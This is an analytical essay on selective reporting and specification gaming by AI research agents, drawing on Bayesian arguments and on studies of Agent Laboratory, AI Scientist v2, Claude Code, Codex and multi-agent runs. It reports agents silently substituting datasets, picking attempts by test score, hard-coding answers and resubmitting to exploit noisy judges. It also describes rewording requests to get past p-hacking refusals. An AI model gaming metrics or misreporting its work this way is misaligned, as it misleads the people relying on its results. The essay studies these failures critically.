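A Bayesian can accept Jaynes's conclusion and still distrust a selective report, because both researchers in his example reported every patient. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an arguer selling a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but may omit facts, and mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who can't inspect the box learns both that it has a blue stamp and that the arguer chose to mention it.

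The classifier example shows how much this matters. Suppose a method with a real general advantage has an 80% chance of winning on any given dataset, and a method without one has a 50% chance. For simplicity, a sweep of the three metrics counts as one win.

If the company had named customer messages in advance, a win there would be 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as probable if the advantage is real as if it isn't, which is mild evidence for the new method. If the agent instead tests four datasets and reports one win if it finds any, it will have a win to report 99.8% of the time if the advantage is real and 93.8% of the time if it isn't. The ratio is then only 1.06, so the reported win is almost no evidence for the new method.

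If the company saw all four results, one win and three losses, it would have evidence against a general advantage, because that pattern is about ten times as probable without one as with one. The company could draw the same conclusion from the single win if it knew that the agent had tested four datasets and reports every win, since it could then infer the three losses. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* describes a similar effect in a model that treats arguments as data points. Once the model allows for missing points, a point below the current average can rationally raise the estimate.

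The two camps disagree about stopping rules but agree about missing rows. Gelman and Loken likewise say that a correct Bayesian analysis must use all the data, not just the highlighted comparison. Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't solve the problem by itself, and Simmons and colleagues warn that it adds more choices, such as what to assume before seeing the data.

### Remedies when reruns are cheap

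The traditional remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 12 conditions each result must be significant at about the 0.4% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, even if the conditions are correlated. With noise of one point, the new method would need to lead by about 2.6 points in a condition instead of 1.6. A real gain of two points would then pass 26% of the time, down from 64%.

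Simmons and colleagues rejected this remedy for psychology because nobody can say how many liberties contributed to a finding, and arguments over the count would give researchers new liberties. An agent's runs are easier to count because its trace records each one. But the trace omits the analyses the agent would have chosen if the data had looked different, and an agent that starts again in a new session may leave the earlier runs out of the count.

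Fa and Culjak argue that if analysis becomes easier, looking for ways a claim could fail should become easier too, and that agents should publish these attempts with the claim. They point to POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues in which agents design a series of tests meant to refute a hypothesis. It turns each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each test remains valid given the earlier ones, the agent can multiply the e-values as it goes and stop at any point, because when there is no effect the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. But the guarantee fails if the agent leaves out unfavourable tests, and POPPER so far works only with existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment to settle a question.

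Another remedy is to report everything. Simmons and his co-authors would require researchers to list all the variables they collected and all the conditions they ran, and to report the results with any excluded data put back in. They suggest using the word "only", as in "we ran only these 12 conditions", so that an author who leaves out a condition has to write something false.

Reporting every condition takes one small table when there are 12. With 1,000, nobody will read the table, so the agent has to summarise it, which gives it another chance to select. Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the comparisons together in a multilevel model, which pulls extreme results towards the average depending on how noisy they are. They admit that the results can be sensitive to the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons, as there are with 12 conditions.

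A single final test on held-out data avoids the counting problem, because the result doesn't depend on how many analyses the agent tried beforehand. The company withholds some customer messages from the agent, the agent commits to one method and one claim, and the company runs the test once. The company could even use next month's messages, which the agent can't have seen.

The test must be large enough to detect a gain worth having, and the company must not let the agent try again after a failure. The company also needs to keep track of its other agents, because if 12 agents each test a useless method once on separate held-out data, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 46%. A manager who hears only from the successful agent has the same misleading evidence as at the start of the example.

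### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers now often use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts. This weakens ordinary preregistration, because the texts and the model are available before registration. A researcher or an agent can try 50 prompts, find one that gives the desired answer and then preregister it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. The researcher settles the procedure using current models, then registers the prompts, settings, analysis and rules for invalid answers, along with a precise description of which future models will qualify. When the first qualifying model comes out, she runs the registered analysis on it. She can't have tuned her prompt to that model, because it didn't exist when she registered.

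The team tried this on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs. The team tested 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four companies. It counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or said the later day had fewer calories in at least 53% of the pairs.

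In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. Thomas and her co-authors also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model was Grok 4.20, and six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on it. When they simulated a researcher who picked the most promising configuration, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

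The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because much of what the protocol blocked in this task may have been luck, which any fresh test would have removed, rather than prompts that reliably push models towards one answer. A model guessing at random would score at least 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so a lucky first result would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, very close to the observed 72.7%. Thomas and colleagues chose the low bar to detect small shifts, and they acknowledge that the evidence covers only two simple tasks with 100 items each.

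The protocol adds little delay, as the median wait for the next qualifying model was about 10 days in the period the team studied. In the diary task, they detected no loss in the ability to pick up real effects. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would not work as well, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

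A researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that works. Thomas and her co-authors reply that this is a problem for all preregistration, and that registries have some defences, such as blocking near-duplicate plans and making plans public after a delay. These defences were developed for people, who have to fill in the forms themselves. An agent can write 500 plans that differ enough to pass as separate studies, so a registry would need to link each plan to its principal and show readers how many other plans that principal had filed.

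## Motivated or arbitrary: what experiments on research agents show

Suppose the company keeps receiving reports that mention only customer messages, the one dataset on which the new method won. This favourable selection could have at least three causes.

The agent may prefer results that favor the new method. This would be motivated selection, and the agent would have reported the results on court judgments instead if the new method had performed better there.

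The choice may also be arbitrary, as when the agent with the badly written script kept whichever dataset came first. Choices made from habit or convenience are similar, because they don't depend on how the result looks either.

Or the software around the language model may do the selecting. It might run four attempts, one for each dataset, and pass only the best-scoring one to the model that writes the report, so that model may have no record of the other three.

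An experimenter can tell these causes apart by reordering the list and swapping the scores. If an agent's choice depends arbitrarily on the order of the list, reordering it changes what the agent reports. If either the model or the software favours good results, swapping the scores changes the outcome, and the experimenter can then check which of them made the choice. Luo and colleagues ran both tests on two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, each of which can turn a prompt into a finished paper without human help.

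### Twenty datasets of invented symbols

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that no language model would have seen it in training. With a familiar task, a high score might come from memory, and a system might choose a dataset simply because it is famous. Each example in the invented task is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The right answer is "accept" if the row meets all of them and "reject" otherwise.

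The team built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The harder ones had longer rows, more kinds of symbol or more complicated rules. Each system had to choose four datasets to test its own method. For each dataset, it saw only a meaningless five-letter code and a baseline score, which the team had set higher for the easier datasets. The team shuffled the order of the datasets for every run.

Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. A system choosing four at random would pick those four about once in 4,800 runs. Without the baseline scores, Agent Laboratory still took the first four in 79.6% of 927 runs. Since the list was in random order, the first four were no easier than the rest on average, so this choice was arbitrary.

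The AI Scientist v2 generated 1,000 research ideas, 350 of which named their datasets. With baseline scores, 47.1% of its dataset choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without them, 18.0% did, close to the 20% expected from an even spread.

This looks like a preference for flattering tests, since a new method will probably score well on an easy dataset. But a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. If the baseline is 98%, the largest possible gain is two points, so a system looking for an impressive improvement might do better with a low baseline. The AI Scientist v2 may also have treated high scores as a sign of a respectable benchmark. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the team tied every baseline to the difficulty of its dataset.

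Both systems chose before running any experiments, so neither could have been picking the datasets on which its own method had won.

### Two metrics that disagree

To find out whether the systems report whichever metric looks better, the team designed two that were equally valid. One gives more weight to rows with a greater variety of shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of C over correctly classified rows) / (sum of C over all rows)

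Here C is the number of different shapes in a row, from 1 to 4. Colour-weighted accuracy is the same except that C counts colours.

The two metrics gave nearly identical scores on clean data. The team then made the scores diverge by mislabelling part of the test data. In one setting, it mislabelled 30% of the rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more than colour-weighted accuracy. A simple classifier scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. In the other setting, the team mislabelled 30% of the rows that contained all four colours, and the same classifier scored 66.6% on the shape-weighted metric and 61.6% on the colour-weighted one.

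The team also varied which metric the prompt mentioned first. Each system did 10 runs for each combination of noise and order, 40 in total.

Agent Laboratory used only shape-weighted accuracy in all 20 runs where that metric came first, including the 10 where it gave the lower score. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory chose the metric in these runs while planning, before it had any results. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, it used both metrics in 17 of 20 runs.

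The remaining three runs are more suspicious, because Agent Laboratory used only shape-weighted accuracy and in all three the noise had favoured that metric. But with 10 runs in each setting, a split at least as uneven as three to none would arise by chance about one time in five.

The AI Scientist v2 used both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. It used shape-weighted accuracy alone in two runs, both in the setting that made that metric look worse than the other. In the remaining 16 runs it used neither and reported something else, such as its training loss or a metric it had devised.

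Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 deliberately misused metrics. This finding is strongest for Agent Laboratory's shape-first runs, where the system kept to an unflattering metric. It is weaker for the 16 runs in which The AI Scientist v2 substituted a different metric, because the experiment controlled only the two metrics in the prompt and the substitute could have been flattering.

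### Scores above the ceiling

The team also checked whether the systems let test data leak into training. It secretly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the examples. In some runs it flipped labels only in the test data and the validation data (used to compare versions during development), and in others it flipped them in the training data too. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a classifier that has learned the true rule will score only 80%. A score well above 80% suggests that the classifier has learned the wrong labels too.

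Neither system looked at the test data during training, but some of each system's 20 runs beat the ceiling. Agent Laboratory did so once, scoring 71% against a ceiling of 70% after testing on only part of the data. In another run, which stayed below the ceiling, it generated its own dataset and logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. It disclosed neither change in its papers.

The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the ceiling in five runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had cut down the supplied datasets or made new ones, sometimes without saying so in its papers.

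A reader who sees 100% will assume it refers to the dataset the principal supplied, so the report is misleading whatever the system's reasons were. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favoured shortcuts that scored well. A system may have made a small dataset for convenience, then kept that attempt because the feedback favoured it.

### Which attempt gets written up

Both systems make several attempts at a project, score them and choose one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues call the scoring component a reward function, although here it only ranks attempts and doesn't train the language model. In both systems, this component had access to the test scores.

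The team collected 20 projects with five attempts each. In the original version of each project, the attempts ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In a second version, the team reversed the test scores, so that the attempt that had done best in training and validation appeared to do worst on the test. Each system chose among the five attempts 10 times per project, for 200 choices in each version.

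| Attempt's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores gave the best one to the attempt with the worst training and validation scores, and The AI Scientist v2 then chose that attempt almost half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less. The reversal would have changed nothing if the scoring component had ignored the test scores.

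The reversal is artificial. Real attempts seldom do best in validation and worst on the test, so the table doesn't show how much these systems inflate an ordinary result. A careful researcher might also distrust an attempt that did well in validation and then failed the test, but once she has used the test scores to choose, she can't report the winning score as if it came from a single final test. That score will be too high on average, for the same reason that the best score from 12 conditions is.

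This behaviour fits the definition of motivated selection, since the system switches attempts as soon as another one looks better. However, the switching happens in a component that the designers built to pick the best attempt and supplied with test scores. Whether to call this the agent's motive depends on whether the component counts as part of the agent. Either way, the developers can fix it by hiding the test scores from the component, although that would not stop a language model from looking for flattering results when it writes the paper.

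A system can select on scores in this way without a language model. *LeakBench* (2026) tests agents that build models to predict what will happen to hospital patients. Some of the available variables, such as a patient's total length of stay, leak information that nobody would have at the time of the prediction. One of the agents kept adding whichever variable most improved its score on validation data. It selected leaking variables, and the agents with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit for leakage. In one comparison on real hospital data, a score of 0.28 (where 1 is perfect) fell to 0.14 without the leak.

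A procedure this simple cannot plausibly be motivated to produce impressive results. *LeakBench* also covers four language models running on local computers, and all of them leaked, whether the prompt was neutral or pressed them for accuracy. Retesting on new patients would not expose the leakage if their records contained the same variables.

### "Fabrication" in the press

NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which draws on a report in *Science*, says that Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 fabricate results when experiments don't go as expected, and run an experiment several times but report only the best outcome. Shah presented the findings at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver.

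The claim about best outcomes matches the selection experiment fairly well, but it omits that the scoring component chose the results. A reader might therefore think a language model considered what to hide.

"Fabricated" needs more qualification. Luo and colleagues describe invented datasets, not invented scores. "Fabrication" is a defensible word if a system passes off its own data as the principal's. But the only reason they give from a log is speed, and they don't report that systems made up data because an experiment had produced disappointing results. NDTV also doesn't mention that the team looked for deliberate misuse of metrics and found no evidence of it.

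Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously. He added that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage.

### What an auditor can find

Shah said that it took "a lot of sleuthing" to track down the problems. To measure how much the logs and code help, Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, look for four kinds of fault. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the team inserted them by hand and altered the logs to match. The model judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added.

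| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting attempts by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the paper alone was practically useless. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from the same team: 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the other records added. In these results the paper is about as uninformative as before, and the trace looks more useful.

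Even with the trace, the auditor would be hard to use. It caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but falsely flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one project in ten had a fault, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones out of every 1,000, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The auditor also missed a third of the projects in which attempts were selected by test score.

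Omissions are especially hard to detect from a paper. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check them. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information. A results table that omits its nine losing rows has the same kind of error.

### When the user wants a result

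In the experiments with invented symbols, the systems had no reason to think that anyone hoped for a particular answer. Real principals often hope for one, and an agent may then select favourable results on their behalf.

P-hacking means trying out analyses until one is statistically significant. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford University report of February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues studied whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both agents for programming and data analysis, do this. The agents refuse some requests to p-hack, but Asher and colleagues got past these refusals by rewording the request.

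*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) cites their work and describes a similar case from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. One user asked an agent to look for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

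A server failure would be a good reason to remove a date, but looking for failures only on dates with bad results is the same mistake as checking for blank files only after a loss. An agent that recognises p-hacking by name may miss it when the user asks for valid reasons to remove dates, because every reason it finds may be true. The company that ran the A/B tests now audits finished sessions for requests and proposals of this kind.

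Explicit instructions can affect an agent's conclusion more than its analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex were told to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. Although the estimates barely changed, Claude Code reversed its verdict on the hypothesis. Codex did not, and none of its 20 runs under this instruction relaxed the significance threshold to 10%.

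A reader who compared only the two agents' estimates would have missed this difference. In the classifier example, the equivalent would be an agent that ran all 12 conditions properly, recorded the nine losses and then concluded that the new method was better.

*Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) offers a way to test whether agents search for significance when nobody asks them to, which these cases don't settle. Agents analysed data using difference-in-differences, a design that compares how an outcome changes over time in two groups. The researchers then reran each agent's final analysis with options the agent had not chosen. For instance, if an agent had measured employment by total headcount, they tried counting only full-time employees. If an agent ignores significance when choosing options, its choices should produce significant results about as often as the alternatives.

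The agents' behaviour varied with the model and the context. Statistical significance did not explain all of their choices, and they also seemed to choose what they considered sensible. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, but this doesn't rule out selection, because an agent can pick the most favourable of several sound analyses.

### A society of 936 agents

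For 12 weeks between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a paper server and chat rooms. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues published the results as *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), people chose the topics and budgets, and the agents ran the experiments and wrote 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models.

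Only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total. One correction, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, opened with the words "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE".

This counts against a general preference for positive results, but only weakly, because negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones. The agents also overstated their negative results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. An agent would make this mistake if it compared two classifiers with one seed, found a half-point difference where scores commonly shift by two points, and concluded that the methods were equally good.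 The agents may have overclaimed because negative results earned credit or because they had learned a mistake that human researchers often make, and the figures fit both explanations.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as its editor and referees. When the referees stopped working because credits had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it found that the code in each did not match the claims. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and was no longer statistically significant.

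The journal's referees did much worse when they read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. Leaving the limitation out would therefore help an agent win such referees' approval. Running the code gave clearer answers. When a guest editor turned referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the paper's headline conclusion.

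Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human papers and rated the agents' claims as better matched to their evidence, by 2.08 points on a 10-point scale. This rating deserves little weight because the Gemini models saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judges the team had checked failed a simple test involving scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the study has not been peer reviewed and that the laboratories self-reported how much people had intervened.

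### From the systems of 2025 to current models

Luo and colleagues' results on lists, metrics and test scores come from 2025 systems. Their copy of The AI Scientist v2, for example, used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write code. A current model may well be less likely to take the first four datasets on a list. But a better model would not by itself stop the system from selecting attempts by test score, because the surrounding software would still make the test scores available.

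*Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), which includes current models, analyses an AI judge's verdicts on papers by nine agents. The judge found selective reporting in 5% of the relevant checks and unfair treatment of baselines in 8%. Mismatches between the paper and the code were far more common, at 52%. The mismatch rate was zero for GPT-6 Astra, 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 56% and 84% for the six agents with the highest rates.

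These figures suggest that careless reporting is a bigger problem than selection, but they may exaggerate the difference. A judge can find a mismatch by comparing a number in the paper with one in the code, but to find selective reporting it has to notice that something is missing.

Current evidence on narrowed tests is also hard to interpret. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents worked on open scientific problems with detailed instructions, plenty of computing power and no imposed time limit. In 21 of 64 submissions, they cut the required work without permission by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower goal. An easier comparison saves effort and can also make a method look better, so the agents may have chosen it for either reason. An experimenter could test which by letting an agent choose between a comparison that takes little work but makes its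 method look bad and one that takes more work but makes it look good.

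## Specification gaming: meeting the instruction while defeating its purpose

A company that delegates research to an AI agent has to express what it wants in words or as a score, and neither will capture it completely. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

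Their examples come mostly from reinforcement learning. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which is much easier than stacking and also raises the bottom face.

Some unexpected solutions are brilliant. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, astonished experts with a move that helped it win a game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place this move and the flipped block on one spectrum, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, whereas nobody wanted an upside-down block. We therefore need to know what an agent's principal wanted before we can say whether the agent gamed its instructions.

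### Hackable proxies

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what somebody really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of when a proxy can go wrong. They call a way of behaving a policy, π, and write J(π) for the total reward it earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

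J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't increase its reward by switching to a plan that cleans fewer rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, it can, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms.

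The same thing can happen with the company's four datasets. Suppose each win is worth the same to the company. If it scores new methods on three of the datasets, a method with a higher score never has fewer wins overall. But if it scores them only on customer messages and news articles, a method that wins only on customer messages gets 1 point, while one that wins on both court judgments and scientific papers gets none, despite winning on twice as many datasets.

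Even the three-dataset score can rank agents wrongly when their results vary by chance. Suppose the company leaves scientific papers out of the score. One agent always delivers a method that wins on customer messages and scientific papers, for a score of 1 and a true value of 2. Nine times out of ten, a second agent delivers a method that wins on news articles and court judgments, and the rest of the time it delivers a useless one. Its score and true value both average 1.8, so it scores higher than the first agent even though its work is less valuable on average.

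Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can mix its policies at random in any proportion, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Almost any practical metric is hackable by this standard, so knowing that a metric is hackable does little to predict what a particular agent will do. The definition covers what could go wrong, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative.

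*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more strictly. The proxy must have been reasonable to begin with, and the true reward must fall below a threshold. A company that paid by the page and received a long, empty report would have little reason to call that hacking, because length was never a sensible measure of research. For the classifier, a natural threshold is the true reward from the decision the company would have made without a report. The write-up that mentions only customer messages falls below this threshold if the company mostly sorts long texts, because the company would have kept its better classifier without that report.

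### When the agent picks the metric

These definitions assume that somebody has fixed a specification before the agent starts. That was true in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, where the agent could not alter its evaluation criteria. The developers reported several metrics, explained to the agent why each one mattered, and had people check the work between runs. These measures reduced the agent's fixation on its main metric, but it still optimised a single number.

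The agent in the classifier example chose its own metrics. Suppose the new method had won only on calibration, and the agent had then made calibration its only metric. It is hard to say which specification the agent would have gamed, because no one had given it one.

An agent that reports a flattering metric might be gaming whoever judges the report. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the evaluator in an automated research system as a proxy that the system optimises in place of true research quality. If an AI reviewer scores the finished paper, a flattering metric may raise that score. But often there is no reviewer, only a manager who reads the report. According to *pAI/MSc* (2026), evaluation becomes part of the problem in open-ended research, and no single short-term score captures novelty, correctness and long-run value.

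A better answer is that the company's request was the specification, and that choosing a metric was part of carrying it out. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent games an instruction if it satisfies the words and defeats the purpose. The instruction doesn't have to contain a number.
2. A principal who asks whether a method works wants to learn whether it works.
3. The agent could tell that the principal wanted to learn this.
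4. The agent chose a metric, or a row of results, that answered the question as worded but left the principal with a false belief.
5. So the agent gamed the instruction, even though it designed the test itself.

The first premise fits Krakovna and colleagues' use of "specification", which covers the training environment and other design choices as well as the reward. The second premise depends on the wording of the request. An auditor can check the fourth against the trace.

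Most of the disagreement will be about whether the agent could tell that its choice defeated the instruction's purpose. The original definition does not require this, and the robot arm did not know what anyone wanted. But without some such condition, every poor choice of metric would count as gaming, including the honest mistake of an agent that reports accuracy because nobody told it that rare topics matter.

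Some evidence suggests that current models can tell when they are defeating an instruction's purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. These were blatant cases, though. It is much easier to see that nobody wants a broken scorer than to see that a company cares more about accuracy than calibration.

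The answer depends on what the company disclosed. If its files show that most of its texts are court judgments, an agent that read them could tell that a win on customer messages isn't conclusive. If the company disclosed nothing, the agent should ask or state its assumption.

The argument also applies to an agent that could have worked out the purpose but carelessly didn't. Such an agent meets every premise, even though it didn't pick the metric because it was favourable. Those who think gaming involves aiming at a score would call this negligence instead. That seems a reasonable name for it, but the company still has the same bad report and the same right to complain about it.

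### Three instructions

The argument that selective reporting is specification gaming is strongest when the company says, "Find out whether the method works." That instruction states its purpose, so an agent that runs all 12 conditions and reports only the three in which the method won has clearly defeated it.

If the company says, "Make the best case for the method," the second premise does not hold. The company has asked for advocacy, as a sales team might, so the agent can present only the dataset on which the method won without gaming the instruction. The agent could still act dishonestly, for example by inventing a score. It should also tell the company about the nine losses, even if they don't belong in the sales document.

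The instruction "Raise this score" is harder to interpret because the purpose behind the score may be unstated. A company looking for holes in its scoring code would be pleased with an agent that exploits one. Usually, however, the score is a proxy for another goal.

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of instruction to two agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent had to write a program that identifies the verses in a computer's rough transcript of a Quran recitation and splits the text accordingly. The score measured error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

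Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. Both agents found the same general algorithm, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude Code then stopped, refusing to write special cases for individual recordings and describing its remaining errors as unwinnable. Codex continued and gained most of its advantage by memorising answers. Its finished programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program matched a single garbled transcript to its correct verse.

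The researchers had made memorisation easy. They calculated the score on the same recordings the agents were working with, and their error reports printed the right answers. The instructions did not forbid memorisation. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the agents "inferred two different implicit specifications from one explicit one".

In a second study, the researchers held back some recordings, told both agents about this, removed the answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex no longer memorised anything. Because all four changes were made at once, the study can't show whether Codex stopped because it was told about the held-out recordings or because it had no answers left to copy.

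Codex also turned out to have the better algorithm. On the held-out recordings, its average error in identifying and splitting verses was 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code, although in one run it mistook a recording that wasn't a recitation for one that was. The researchers had expected Codex's work to transfer badly. An agent that games a score may still have done good work underneath, and the principal can't tell how much until it runs a test that the agent couldn't game. (With three runs per agent on one task, the study doesn't show that either agent behaves this way in general.)

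### The Arcadia Impact runs

Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend, has used groups of agents to automate some of its research. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three of these projects from 2026.

In each run, four to six Claude agents, called workers, received a task and a description of the metric. They submitted findings, each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a held-out metric and posted the score to a leaderboard, and workers could read each other's submissions. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

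The held-out data were hidden, but the scores on them were not, so a worker could submit, look at its score and submit again.

In the first run, the workers had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as the colour red, the animal dog and the shape triangle. A model that has learned a bundle can supply the missing items from some of the others. The score was the model's accuracy on held-out data, provided it stayed coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone smoothly.

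The team later found problems by questioning copies of the workers partway through the run. One worker had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had decided the public metric was uninformative and was working directly on the held-out score. A third had concluded that differences in the held-out score were mostly noise, and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. It explained that "the finalist takes my maximum", and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

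Copying a rival's better idea may be good research, but the near-duplicates are harder to defend. The best of ten scores for an unchanged method is mostly luck, like the best of 12 conditions. The ten runs would have been useful if the worker had reported their average. The team thought this minor cheating had not spoiled the run as a whole.

The essay task went much worse. The workers had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning researchers were picking up Claude's opinions by talking to it. Language models judged the posts. The team hoped the workers would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

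The workers quickly discovered that the judges were inconsistent. In one part of the scoring, the same text received 5.75 once and 3.0 another time. All the workers ended up resubmitting the same post in the hope of a lucky score.

The researchers tried to stop this. They left comments asking the workers to try new things, but the workers reworded some phrases, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring weights, the workers figured out that half the score now came from a model that debated the post. They ran their own debates and decided that this score was noisy too. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one of them had written independently. The workers submitted it, saw that it scored poorly and returned to their old post.

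This would be gaming even if the workers had been told to make the best case, because an advocate may choose favourable evidence, but these workers had largely stopped looking for evidence.

The team ran the task again with a different Claude model, more time, a different number of workers and no interventions, and the same thing happened. The researcher wrote off the whole run and so missed some exceptions. One worker restarted with an empty memory and began collecting data from an online forum instead of resubmitting. Elsewhere, workers used outside models to test their claims, but they went back to chasing scores after losing first place on the leaderboard.

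The team cautions that it had fixed the essay's conclusion in advance and asked the workers to argue for only one side, so they may have inferred that misrepresenting results was acceptable. The rerun used the same task, so it doesn't rule this out. But the first run had no fixed conclusion, and one of its workers still farmed noise.

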